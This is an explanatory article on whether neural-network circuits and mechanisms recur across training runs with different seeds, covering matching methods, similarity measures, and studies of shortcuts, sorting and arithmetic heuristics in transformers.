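# Interpreting Neural Networks Whose Circuits Differ Between Training Runs

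## What would it mean for a circuit to be robust across training runs?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine a trained neural network's activations and weights to explain how it computes its outputs. Developers design the training procedure that finds the weights, but nobody writes down the resulting algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's working view that training produces parameters that implement an algorithm, and that different parts of the network carry out different steps. Researchers try to find out which part carries out which step.

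Training also involves chance. A random number generator picks the starting weights and the order of the data, and a number called the seed determines what it picks. With a new seed, the same architecture and data yield a different network, sometimes one that has learned something different. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most circuit studies analyse a single model, and often a single saved snapshot of it. A published finding about how language models do something has therefore usually been shown in only one model. Whether the finding would hold after retraining depends on what has to stay the same.

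### Two models that copy

Suppose two small language models, A and B, have the same architecture and training data but different seeds. Both can continue a repeated sequence, so given the text *K 7 Q 2 K 7 Q*, both predict *2*.

Both are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (here, single characters) and holds a vector of numbers for every token position at every layer. That vector is the hidden state. Each layer adds something to the previous hidden state, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out in their survey of the field:

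$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the sum after the attention step. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split a hidden state into what each part of the network added to it.

The two kinds of parts are MLPs and attention heads. An MLP, or feed-forward block, transforms each position separately through a wide layer of neurons. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores the current and earlier positions by comparing a "query" vector with their "key" vectors, then adds in a transformed version of the information at the high-scoring positions.

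Two heads are enough to copy a repeated sequence. One head, in an early layer, marks every position with the token just before it, so the position holding the first *2* is marked "preceded by Q". A second head, called an induction head, is in a later layer. It attends from the final *Q* to the position with that mark and copies the token there to the output. Suppose these are head 3 of layer 1 and head 5 of layer 2 in Model A, and head 0 of layer 1 and head 7 of layer 2 in Model B.

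Researchers establish this by intervening on the model. In ablation, they remove a component's signal, or replace it with an uninformative average, to see what depends on it. If ablating head 5 in Model A ruins copying but doesn't affect predictions on ordinary text, then head 5 matters for copying. Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on *K 7 Q 2 K 7 Q* and again on *K 7 Q 9 K 7 Q*, takes head 5's activation from the second run, inserts it into the first, and checks whether the prediction changes from *2* to *9*.

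Heads and neurons are often awkward units to study because a single one can have several roles. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually modelled as directions in its hidden states. For example, "preceded by Q" could be a feature.

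Finding these directions is hard, partly because a network may hold more features than its hidden state has dimensions, by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites each hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder produces a long list of numbers $z$, mostly zeros, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the hidden state from them. In the standard version, training minimises

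$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes using too many dictionary entries. Each entry is a latent, which is to say a candidate feature. An SAE starts from random weights of its own, so it has a seed of its own.

### Mechanism and circuit

Using "mechanism" and "circuit" interchangeably muddles most questions about stability. A mechanism is the computation that a model actually carries out to produce a behaviour. A circuit, as Barez and colleagues define it, is a subgraph of the model's computation that can describe the mechanism. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

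The mechanism Model A uses for copying exists whether or not anyone looks for it, but a circuit is the result of a search and depends on the choices made in that search: which prompts to use, what counts as a node, and how much of the model's performance the circuit must recover. This last quantity, called faithfulness, measures how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour.

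Two circuits can differ even when the mechanism is the same. Suppose Model A has a backup head that does some copying when head 5 fails. One search includes that head and another leaves it out, even though the model's weights are the same. If a search finds nothing in Model B, B might copy by some other route, or the search might have missed the heads. Agreement between circuits can also mislead, because heads that match in two diagrams can compute different things.

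Circuit searches can even differ in what they are meant to explain. Barez and colleagues separate searches for the components behind a capability, tested over a whole dataset of prompts, from searches that trace a single prediction on a single prompt. If a researcher runs the first kind on Model A and the second on Model B, the two circuits may differ for reasons unrelated to the seeds. People mostly want to know whether mechanisms recur, but they have only circuits to compare.

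### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* is the standard starting point for the expectation that findings should recur. In it, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative. The first two were that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

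They described their evidence for it as "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level visual features, such as neurons that detect curves, in several image networks, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and VGG19. They said better evidence would require carefully characterising several features, finding those same features in many models, and then finding the same pattern of weights connecting them. Correlated neurons are not enough, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will fire on many of the same pictures even though they are importantly different features.

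Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality holds strongly, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

### What "analogous" could mean

The word "analogous" leaves a lot open. Two runs can agree at four levels.

| Level | What the two runs share | In the copying example |
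|---|---|---|
| Components | Heads or neurons that pair off and do the same job | Head 5 of layer 2 in A has a counterpart in B, head 7 of layer 2 |
| Features or subspaces | The same properties of the input, in directions that map onto each other | Both models represent "preceded by Q", even if three heads in B share the work of writing it |
| Algorithm | The same steps, whatever carries them out | Both mark each token with its predecessor, then look up the match |
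| Behaviour | The same outputs on the inputs tested | Both predict *2* |

Runs that agree low in the table can still differ higher up. A model that had memorised common repeated phrases would pass a copying test built from those phrases but fail one built from random characters. Sharkey and colleagues give a real example of two algorithms for the same task. People might do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) by carrying digits, while a small transformer trained on it learned a method based on Fourier transforms.

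The second row covers shared subspaces and shared individual features, which are slightly different. A subspace is everything reachable by combining a few directions. Two runs can represent the same two properties in the same plane but use different directions within it for each property, so they share a subspace without sharing individual features.

Barez and colleagues distinguish more coarsely between weak universality, where networks converge on the same algorithms, and strong universality, where they converge on the same representations. They judge the weak form better supported.

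Which level matters depends on the purpose. Biderman and colleagues argue that a statement like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level for a scientific theory if the neurons involved change from run to run. They also note that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats seed-specific details as noise. That is reasonable for a theory of how language models learn, but someone auditing one deployed model may need to know what neuron 347 does.

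How often a circuit recurs across training runs is also separate from how well it performs the task. A general mechanism gives right answers across the whole task, including on inputs unlike the training data. A crude shortcut could form in every run, while a general mechanism could form in only a few.

### Three things that can vary

"We repeated it and got a different answer" can describe three different experiments.

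Retraining the model means running training again from a new seed, which is how Model B was produced. Any part of the computation may change. Retraining an SAE means fitting a second dictionary to Model A's hidden states without changing Model A's weights. The new dictionary can contain different latents even though Model A's computation is the same. Repeating a circuit search also leaves Model A unchanged. The researcher changes the prompts, the type of ablation or the permitted circuit size, and compares the resulting diagrams.

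Results do not carry over between these experiments. With the model fixed, any disagreement must come from the tool or its settings, so it is not evidence that a retrained model would work differently. Consistent results on a fixed model also do not show that retraining would produce the same circuit. If ten searches on Model A all return head 5, the search is consistent on Model A, but the results provide no information about Model B.

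In practice, the sources of variation combine. A researcher who compares latents from Model A with latents from Model B has changed both the model and the SAE. Suppose 55% of the latents have a match, but two SAEs trained on Model A alone share only 60% of theirs. Most of the mismatch then comes from the SAEs. The 55% figure is nearly impossible to interpret without this same-model baseline.

The same problem arises in other areas, such as data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if the model were retrained on reshuffled data, while others hold the actual run fixed. Biderman and colleagues observe that the two approaches answer different questions, which papers commonly confuse.

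### Why parts need matching first

Head 5 in Model A and head 5 in Model B have nothing in common except a number. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so renumbering the heads leaves the model's function unchanged. This is permutation symmetry, and neurons have it too. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, set out the argument for a feed-forward block

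$$\mathrm{FFN}(X) = \phi(XW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

where $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles the neurons. Replace $W_1$ with $W_1P$, $b_1$ with $b_1P$, and $W_2$ with $P^\top W_2$. The neurons' activations now come out in shuffled order, the shuffled rows of $W_2$ undo the shuffle because $PP^\top$ is the identity, and the output is the same as before.

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured how much reordering neurons or attention heads can distort a direct comparison of two models' weights. One comparison used the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an openly available language model, and the version tuned to follow instructions. In one layer, the feed-forward weights of the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 1.000, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction. Wang then randomly shuffled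 the base version's 8,960 neurons in that layer. The similarity fell to 0.002, although the block's output changed by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error. Shuffling attention heads in three models cut the similarity of their attention weights from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

The unshuffled figure shows that neuron numbers carry over from a base model to its instruction-tuned descendant. This happens because the descendant started from the same weights, whereas two runs from different seeds start from different weights.

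The residual stream can be changed even more freely without affecting the function. Li and Shen show that, once the scaling factors in a transformer's normalisation layers have been folded into neighbouring weights, the entire stream can be rotated if every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it applies the reverse. So we can't assume that the direction for "preceded by Q" in Model A has the same meaning in Model B. A head's internal coordinates are also partly arbitrary, so Li and Shen compare heads using products of their weight matrices ($W_QW_K^\top$, which determines where a head attends, and $W_VW_O$, which determines what it copies).

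The basic matching procedure, called weight matching, first finds the rotation that brings the two models' residual streams closest together. It then scores every head in a layer of one model against every head in the same layer of the other and picks the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total mismatch. Neurons are matched in a similar way, and the steps can be repeated, since each affects the others. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also describes two alternatives. Activation matching pairs parts by their activity on a shared dataset, and learned matching optimises the alignment itself.

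A procedure of this kind always returns a pairing. Head 5 would be matched to some head even if Model B had no induction head, so a claim that two components correspond needs a measure of how good the match is.

### Measuring similarity

Four measures do most of the work in this literature, and they disregard different things.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them, ignoring their length:

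$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It works for comparing two latents from SAEs trained on the same model, because their directions are in the same space. It means little between two separately trained models until someone aligns their coordinates.

Jaccard overlap compares two sets, such as the heads in two circuits, by dividing the number of shared members by the number of members in either:

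$$J(S,T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

Two circuits of ten heads each that share eight have an overlap of 8/12, or about 0.67. Across models, this again requires matching first.

The other two compare whole layers and need no matching of individual neurons. Feed the same $n$ inputs to both models and record the activations as matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and each column centred on zero. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted combination of columns in $X$ and another in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible, then for further pairs uncorrelated with those already found. The average of these correlations $\rho_i$ is a common summary, with $p$ the width of the narrower layer:

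$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

CCA scores stay the same under any invertible linear transformation, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proved that any measure with this property generally gives every pair of representations the same score when the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

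Their alternative was centered kernel alignment (CKA). It checks whether the two models regard the same pairs of inputs as similar. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA ignores rotation, renumbering and uniform rescaling, but uneven stretching does affect it. Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one at the same depth. CKA got this right 99.3% of the time and mean CCA 1.4%. The gap was much smaller on transformers, where every measure they tried did reasonably well.

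Two runs can have a high CKA score and still differ greatly, because high-variance directions dominate the score. In the 64-unit second-to-last layer of those image networks, two runs shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, roughly one for each class of image. If "preceded by Q" occupied a low-variance direction, Model B could lack it entirely and the score would hardly change.

Raw scores also need a baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that measures such as CKA give scores above zero even for unrelated representations, and that these scores rise as the layer gets wider relative to the number of inputs. Reporting only the best match among many pairs of layers inflates the score further. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffle which input goes with which row, recompute the score, and count only what exceeds the shuffled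 results. When they applied this correction to earlier evidence that vision and language models converge as they grow, most of the apparent convergence on CKA-like measures disappeared, though agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained. Jaccard overlap also has a chance level, which is about a third for two circuits that each contain a random half of a model's heads.

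## Why do some training runs fail to form a general mechanism?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the training data. Inputs outside the training data don't affect the loss. If a general mechanism and a cruder one both bring the loss close to zero, a run can end with either.

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of about 25 million parameters to add numbers of up to 40 digits. They then tested the models on numbers of up to 100 digits to measure length generalisation, which is success on inputs longer than any in training. To make generalisation easier, they wrote the numbers backwards so that the model could start with the units, and labelled the digits so that it could find the ones to add. Ten runs used the same data in the same order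 and differed only in their starting weights. All ten reached a training loss near zero and added perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. At 100 digits, the best runs were still almost perfect, but others were far less accurate.

Zhou and colleagues then combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders. Data order made a large difference even when the starting weights stayed the same, although some starting weights did well regardless of data order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training, so a run's final accuracy depends partly on the luck of when training stops.

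### Two clusters of outcomes

Fifteen runs are enough to show that chance matters, but too few to show the range of outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from 250 seeds per model size on a counting task and 200 per size on addition.

In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and must count from the first to the second. Training sequences had at most 30 numbers, and test sequences had 60. The addition task again used reversed, labelled digits, with training on up to 35 digits and testing on 40. Zhao and colleagues enlarged the models by adding layers and by adding attention heads to each layer.

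At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that solved the longer problems fairly reliably and one that mostly failed. Few runs fell in between, so an average over all the runs would describe almost none of them.

All runs of the smallest models fell in the failing cluster. For addition, successful runs first appeared at three layers in models with eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer in models with six layers. They appeared abruptly as a separate group, rather than through gradual improvement across all runs. Zhao and colleagues interpret this point as the minimum capacity for the task. In the counting task, one-layer models failed at length 60 for every seed and width, although they were nearly perfect at length 30. More seeds are unlikely to help such a model, though 250 failures out of 250 runs are still compatible with a success rate of about 1%.

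Capacity above the minimum makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it. For addition, some runs failed even at the largest sizes tested. Extra capacity can even lower average accuracy. This happened over one range of widths in the counting task because fewer runs succeeded as the models became wider, although the successful runs kept improving.

### How a gradual change can look like a sudden jump

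These clusters bear on a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Evidence for them usually comes from one model at each size. Suppose that a successful run scores 95% on some test, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily with model size:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
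| Average score over many runs | 14% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 86% |
| One possible set of single runs | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The average score rises by 18 points at every step, but a researcher who trains only one model per size doesn't see this. With these numbers, the researcher has a 57% chance of seeing the score jump once from 5% to 95% and stay there. If the jump happens at size 3, the researcher could easily conclude that the ability requires that size, but a colleague who repeats the experiment might see the jump at size 4. In another 41% of cases, the score drops at least once as size increases, which looks like noise or an unexplained loss of ability. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different shapes.

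The real results had this pattern. For addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more gradually, except from two layers to three, where success first became possible. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick out some seeds whose scores jumped with size and others whose scores rose almost linearly.

### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

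Sceptics attribute emergence to harsh scoring. If a 40-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time, independently, gets 1.5% of such answers right. At 99% per token, it gets 67% right. A modest, smooth improvement in per-token accuracy then looks like a sudden jump in ability.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure. For each test sequence, they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, and averaged this over all sequences:

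$$\mathrm{error}(f,X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{i} L\big(f(x_{0\ldots i-1}),x_i\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on token $x_i$ given the correct tokens before it. They used the worst token because even failing models get most tokens right, so an average over tokens would hide the failure.

The addition runs still formed two clusters when scored on a continuous measure. With such a measure, a small change in a model's predictions makes only a small change in its score, but there will be a gap between the clusters if training produces no runs with intermediate scores. When some models have a procedure that works at 40 digits and the rest don't, any measure sensitive to the difference will separate them. The split was less clear for counting, where the failed runs had a wide range of losses. Zhao and colleagues measured only behaviour in these experiments, so one cluster could contain several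 different mechanisms.

### Competition for capacity, and too little relevant data

Training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, using 80 different reinitialisations for each mixture.

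With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one cluster of models stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or better. Training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model three times as large, formed no cluster near zero at the 10% mixture.

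The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on exam questions, where a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The general training loss for the same kind of run had a distribution with one smooth peak, so someone watching only that loss could not have told that some of the models had missed a skill.

These clusters differ mostly in answer format, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning ability splits in the same way. The 80 models also shared nearly all of their starting weights, which makes them less independent than runs trained from scratch.

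Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that skills compete for limited capacity, and that initialisation and data order influence which ones win. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) offers a theory of such competition, worked out for factual knowledge. It treats a model as having a fixed budget of capacity to divide between a common kind of data and a rare one. If the rare kind makes up a share $r$ of training, using a bit of capacity on it lowers the total loss only when

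$$r \times (\text{loss saved on rare data}) > (1-r) \times (\text{loss saved on common data})$$

Suppose this bit of capacity would reduce loss by 2 units on the rare data or by 0.1 on the common data. Using it for the rare data lowers overall loss more only if that data makes up more than about 4.8% of the total. A larger model has already learned most of the common data, so the same capacity might reduce loss on the common data by only 0.02, which lowers the threshold to about 1%. The paper proves that such thresholds exist and that they fall as a power law as model size grows.

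This would explain why the larger Qwen model needed fewer exam questions. It also connects two causes of failure, too little relevant data and too small a model, because the amount of data needed depends on the model's size. But the theory describes the best possible division of capacity, which is the same for every seed, so it can't explain why 80 models with the same data and size reached two different outcomes. Chance must affect the outcome near the threshold, where neither option is much better than the other.

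A training run can fail to form a general mechanism even when the network has not lost capacity. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) describes models that learn to solve equations by trial and error, where some seeds got stuck and others broke through. The stuck runs had learned something that worked mainly on the easiest equations. At least 85% of their successful solutions were for the easiest class, while the other runs' successes were spread over all the classes. The share of neurons that had stopped responding was 0% in both groups, which rules out the suspected explanation that the stuck networks had lost capacity this way.

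### A shortcut that already lowers the loss

If a model learns an easy partial solution, training can stop pushing it toward a general one. Zhao and colleagues studied this with English questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, "doesn't". Every question in the training data fit both rules, so the only hints favoring either rule came from sentences the model had to repeat unchanged.

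When 90% of those hints favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70% on test sentences where the two rules give different answers, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the extra layers let models follow one rule consistently, but not always the correct one. Some runs learned the crude rule even when all the hints favoured the correct one.

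In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks that several rules could solve. All the models had perfect accuracy on familiar data. The researchers could use attention patterns on that data to predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar inputs. However, ablation showed that some of these patterns suppressed the rule they predicted, so a pattern can indicate that a model will generalise without being part of the mechanism that makes it generalise.

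Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, followed a shortcut through training. Their models received five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and had to determine whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even, which requires attending to one number instead of combining five. Chou and Hoang set how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the models on 2,048 sequences where it always gave the wrong one. They counted a run as generalising if it got all 2,048 right at any check during training. These are the numbers of successful seeds out of 30:

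| Model | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

In the one-layer results, fewer runs learned the sum when the shortcut was more reliable, which fits the usual worry about shortcuts. The two-layer results showed the opposite pattern. They were worst in the balanced condition, where the shortcut was useless, even though balancing the data is a standard remedy for shortcuts.

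The 23 successful runs also picked up the shortcut, and it formed at similar strength whether or not a model went on to generalise. Chou and Hoang measured how closely the models' attention scores ranked the numbers by size, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking. In every type of model trained with a 70% or 90% shortcut, this measure peaked between 0.95 and 0.99.

The models differed in whether something later displaced it. In the one-layer, one-head models at 90%, the measure was still 0.97 at the end of training. In the two-layer, two-head models, it fell from 0.98 to 0.68 on average, while the heads' output increasingly encoded whether numbers were odd or even. Among these two-layer models, the successful seeds ended with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% for the seeds that failed.

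Chou and Hoang attribute this to the shortcut becoming saturated. Once a model handles 90% of the examples almost perfectly, those examples have little loss left and barely affect the weights. The exceptions, which the model keeps getting wrong, then have a much larger effect, which in the two-layer, two-head models ended up about 17 times as strong on average. A second layer may let the model build the correct method while the first still runs the shortcut. At a balanced ratio, no strong shortcut forms, so nothing saturates and neither group of examples has a much larger effect than the other.

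The evidence for this explanation is correlational. None of the one-layer, one-head models generalised, even though they also had a strong imbalance, with the exceptions pushing about nine times as hard. Nobody has yet altered the push directly to see whether generalisation follows. A second layer isn't always needed either. In a harder version using remainders after division by three, a one-layer model succeeded in 15 of 30 runs and the best two-layer model in 8.

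Success could also be temporary. When Chou and Hoang increased weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at the 90% ratio reached a perfect score at some point, but 15 of them later lost it.

### Two ways to sort a list

In the parity task, the shortcut gives wrong answers on some training examples, but sorting has two solutions that both look perfect in training. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to sort lists of 16 different numbers. A single attention layer can do this task in principle.

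Gatmiry and colleagues then ablated the second layer's attention. Accuracy stayed perfect in some runs and fell to almost zero in others, with almost no runs in between. The runs that stayed accurate had a single-stage solution. At each step, their first head attends to several numbers slightly larger than the last one it sorted, and later parts of the network seem to select the right one. The other runs had a two-stage solution, in which the first head appears to give the second a rough upper limit for the next number, so the second can search a narrower range. When the researchers forced the first head to attend to a different number, the second head's search range moved with it.

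Only the two-stage solution worked on longer lists, because longer lists have smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers in sorted order. If the numbers come from 1 to 128, the average gap is about 7.6 in a random list of 16 and about 2 in a list of 64, and a list of all 128 has no gap larger than 1. Single-stage models fail on lists of consecutive numbers even when those lists are short. Random training lists almost never consist of consecutive numbers, so this weakness adds almost nothing to the training loss and training doesn't remove it.

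When both layers' starting weights had the same scale, 26% of 100 seeds gave the two-stage solution. Raising the scale of the second layer's starting weights from 0.010 to 0.013 produced the two-stage solution in every run, while raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 instead produced it in none. This is plausibly because the layer with larger starting weights learns faster and takes over the task. The apparent chance here comes from small differences at the start of training, which a developer can control once someone has identified them.

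More capacity doesn't necessarily lead to a general solution. As Gatmiry and colleagues widened the models' hidden states, the share of runs that learned the two-stage solution fell from 100% to zero, perhaps because a wide model can tell neighbouring numbers apart with one layer. A solution that uses more of the network isn't always more general either. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage solution worked better on longer lists.

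### Many narrow rules

Some language models trained on ordinary text seem to do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, rather than by using a school method or a memorised table. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each make some answers more likely.

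They first found a circuit in Llama 3 8B in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons per layer in those MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the performance.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each neuron was active. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one active neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those results. Other neurons respond to an even first number, or to results that leave a particular remainder when divided by a certain number. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score only when the small contributions of many such neurons are added together. The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to types like these.

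Ablation supported this account. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by about 29 points on average, from 95%, on prompts that fitted the type's pattern, and by less on other prompts. Prompts the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, so a shortage of relevant rules didn't cause the mistakes. But the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was weaker on the prompts it got wrong.

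Pythia's developers released snapshots from its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. The rules were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest snapshot that did arithmetic well, and more accumulated as training continued. In Chou and Hoang's two-layer models, by contrast, a better method replaced the early one. The Pythia evidence comes from one training run, however, and another seed might produce a different set of rules.

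Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) later reported, in *Modular Arithmetic*, separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. When they inserted the units group's activations from 261 + 512 (773) into Llama 3 8B as it computed 347 + 231 (578), the model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. Such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence of structured computation beyond mere heuristics. However, their main tests left out sums that require carrying, where the parts of a digit-by-digit method have to interact.

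Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the rules depend on how a problem is phrased. Three Llama 3 models used many of the same neurons for bare sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. In the largest model, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons' activations had almost no effect. The copied activations probably carry the answer itself, so the repair shows that both forms rely on the same neurons to deliver the answer, but reveals less about what went wrong earlier in the computation.

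Heuristics also appear outside arithmetic and in newer models. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A general method would convert both to the same unit, but two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, predicted the models' preferences better than the true difference did. For one Qwen3 model comparing metric lengths, the two cues explained 82% of the variation in how strongly it favoured one answer, and the true difference explained 69%. When the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the cues explained 76% and the true difference explained 2%.

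In all of these experiments, the model answered without writing out intermediate steps, so the results don't establish how a model does arithmetic when it can write those steps out.

### Circuits that change from one subtask to the next

A model with a general method should use it throughout the task. Sun (2025) turned this into a test in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. "Stability" here refers to the circuits of one fixed model across different parts of a task, without retraining.

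Sun divides a task into subtasks, such as sums with particular numbers of digits. For each subtask, every connection $e$ in the model gets a score for how much the error rises when Sun ablates it:

$$c(e)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without that connection, and $L$ measures the error on a problem $x$ with answer $y$. Ranking the connections by this score describes the circuit for the subtask. Two subtasks have similar circuits if their rankings correlate.

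Sun applied this to Gemma-2-2b adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, treating each of the 64 pairs of lengths as a subtask. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the circuits fell into roughly five families. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number. A model with a general method should do equally well on both, since order doesn't affect a sum, but Gemma's accuracy on the two orders sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy declined smoothly within a family but dropped steeply between some neighbouring subtasks from different families, such as six digits plus six and six digits plus seven.

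A model should sometimes use different circuits for different inputs. Sun also gave phi-1.5, another small language model, logical expressions to evaluate. Brackets don't affect the answer when an expression contains only "not", yet the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and adding them cut its accuracy by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer, so the circuits should differ. They did, and accuracy held up much better. Researchers therefore need to know which differences between inputs matter to the task before they can interpret a difference between circuits.

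The link between consistent circuits and generalisation is a correlation, based on a few tasks and models. The measure also compares connections rather than algorithms, so a model that runs the same steps through different parts for long and short numbers would look inconsistent. Sun accepts this, arguing that a model with duplicate parts for the same steps is less likely to generalise than one that reuses a single set.

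### Does a bag of heuristics count as a mechanism?

If a mechanism is whatever computation produces a behaviour, then a bag of heuristics is a mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues call it one, and it meets the ordinary standards: it has identifiable parts, researchers can tell from a prompt which parts should matter, and removing those parts impairs the model's performance in the expected way. On this view, a training run that produces only heuristics has formed a mechanism, but not a general one.

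The case for answering no starts from the premise that people want a mechanism to explain why a model gets answers right, including on inputs nobody has tried. Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a cue that, used alone, gives the wrong answer for some inputs in the task. A list of thousands of such cues may fit a model's behaviour but give little reason to expect its next answer to be right. Sun makes the related point that a model that learns a separate procedure for every input length must fail beyond some length, because its capacity is finite.

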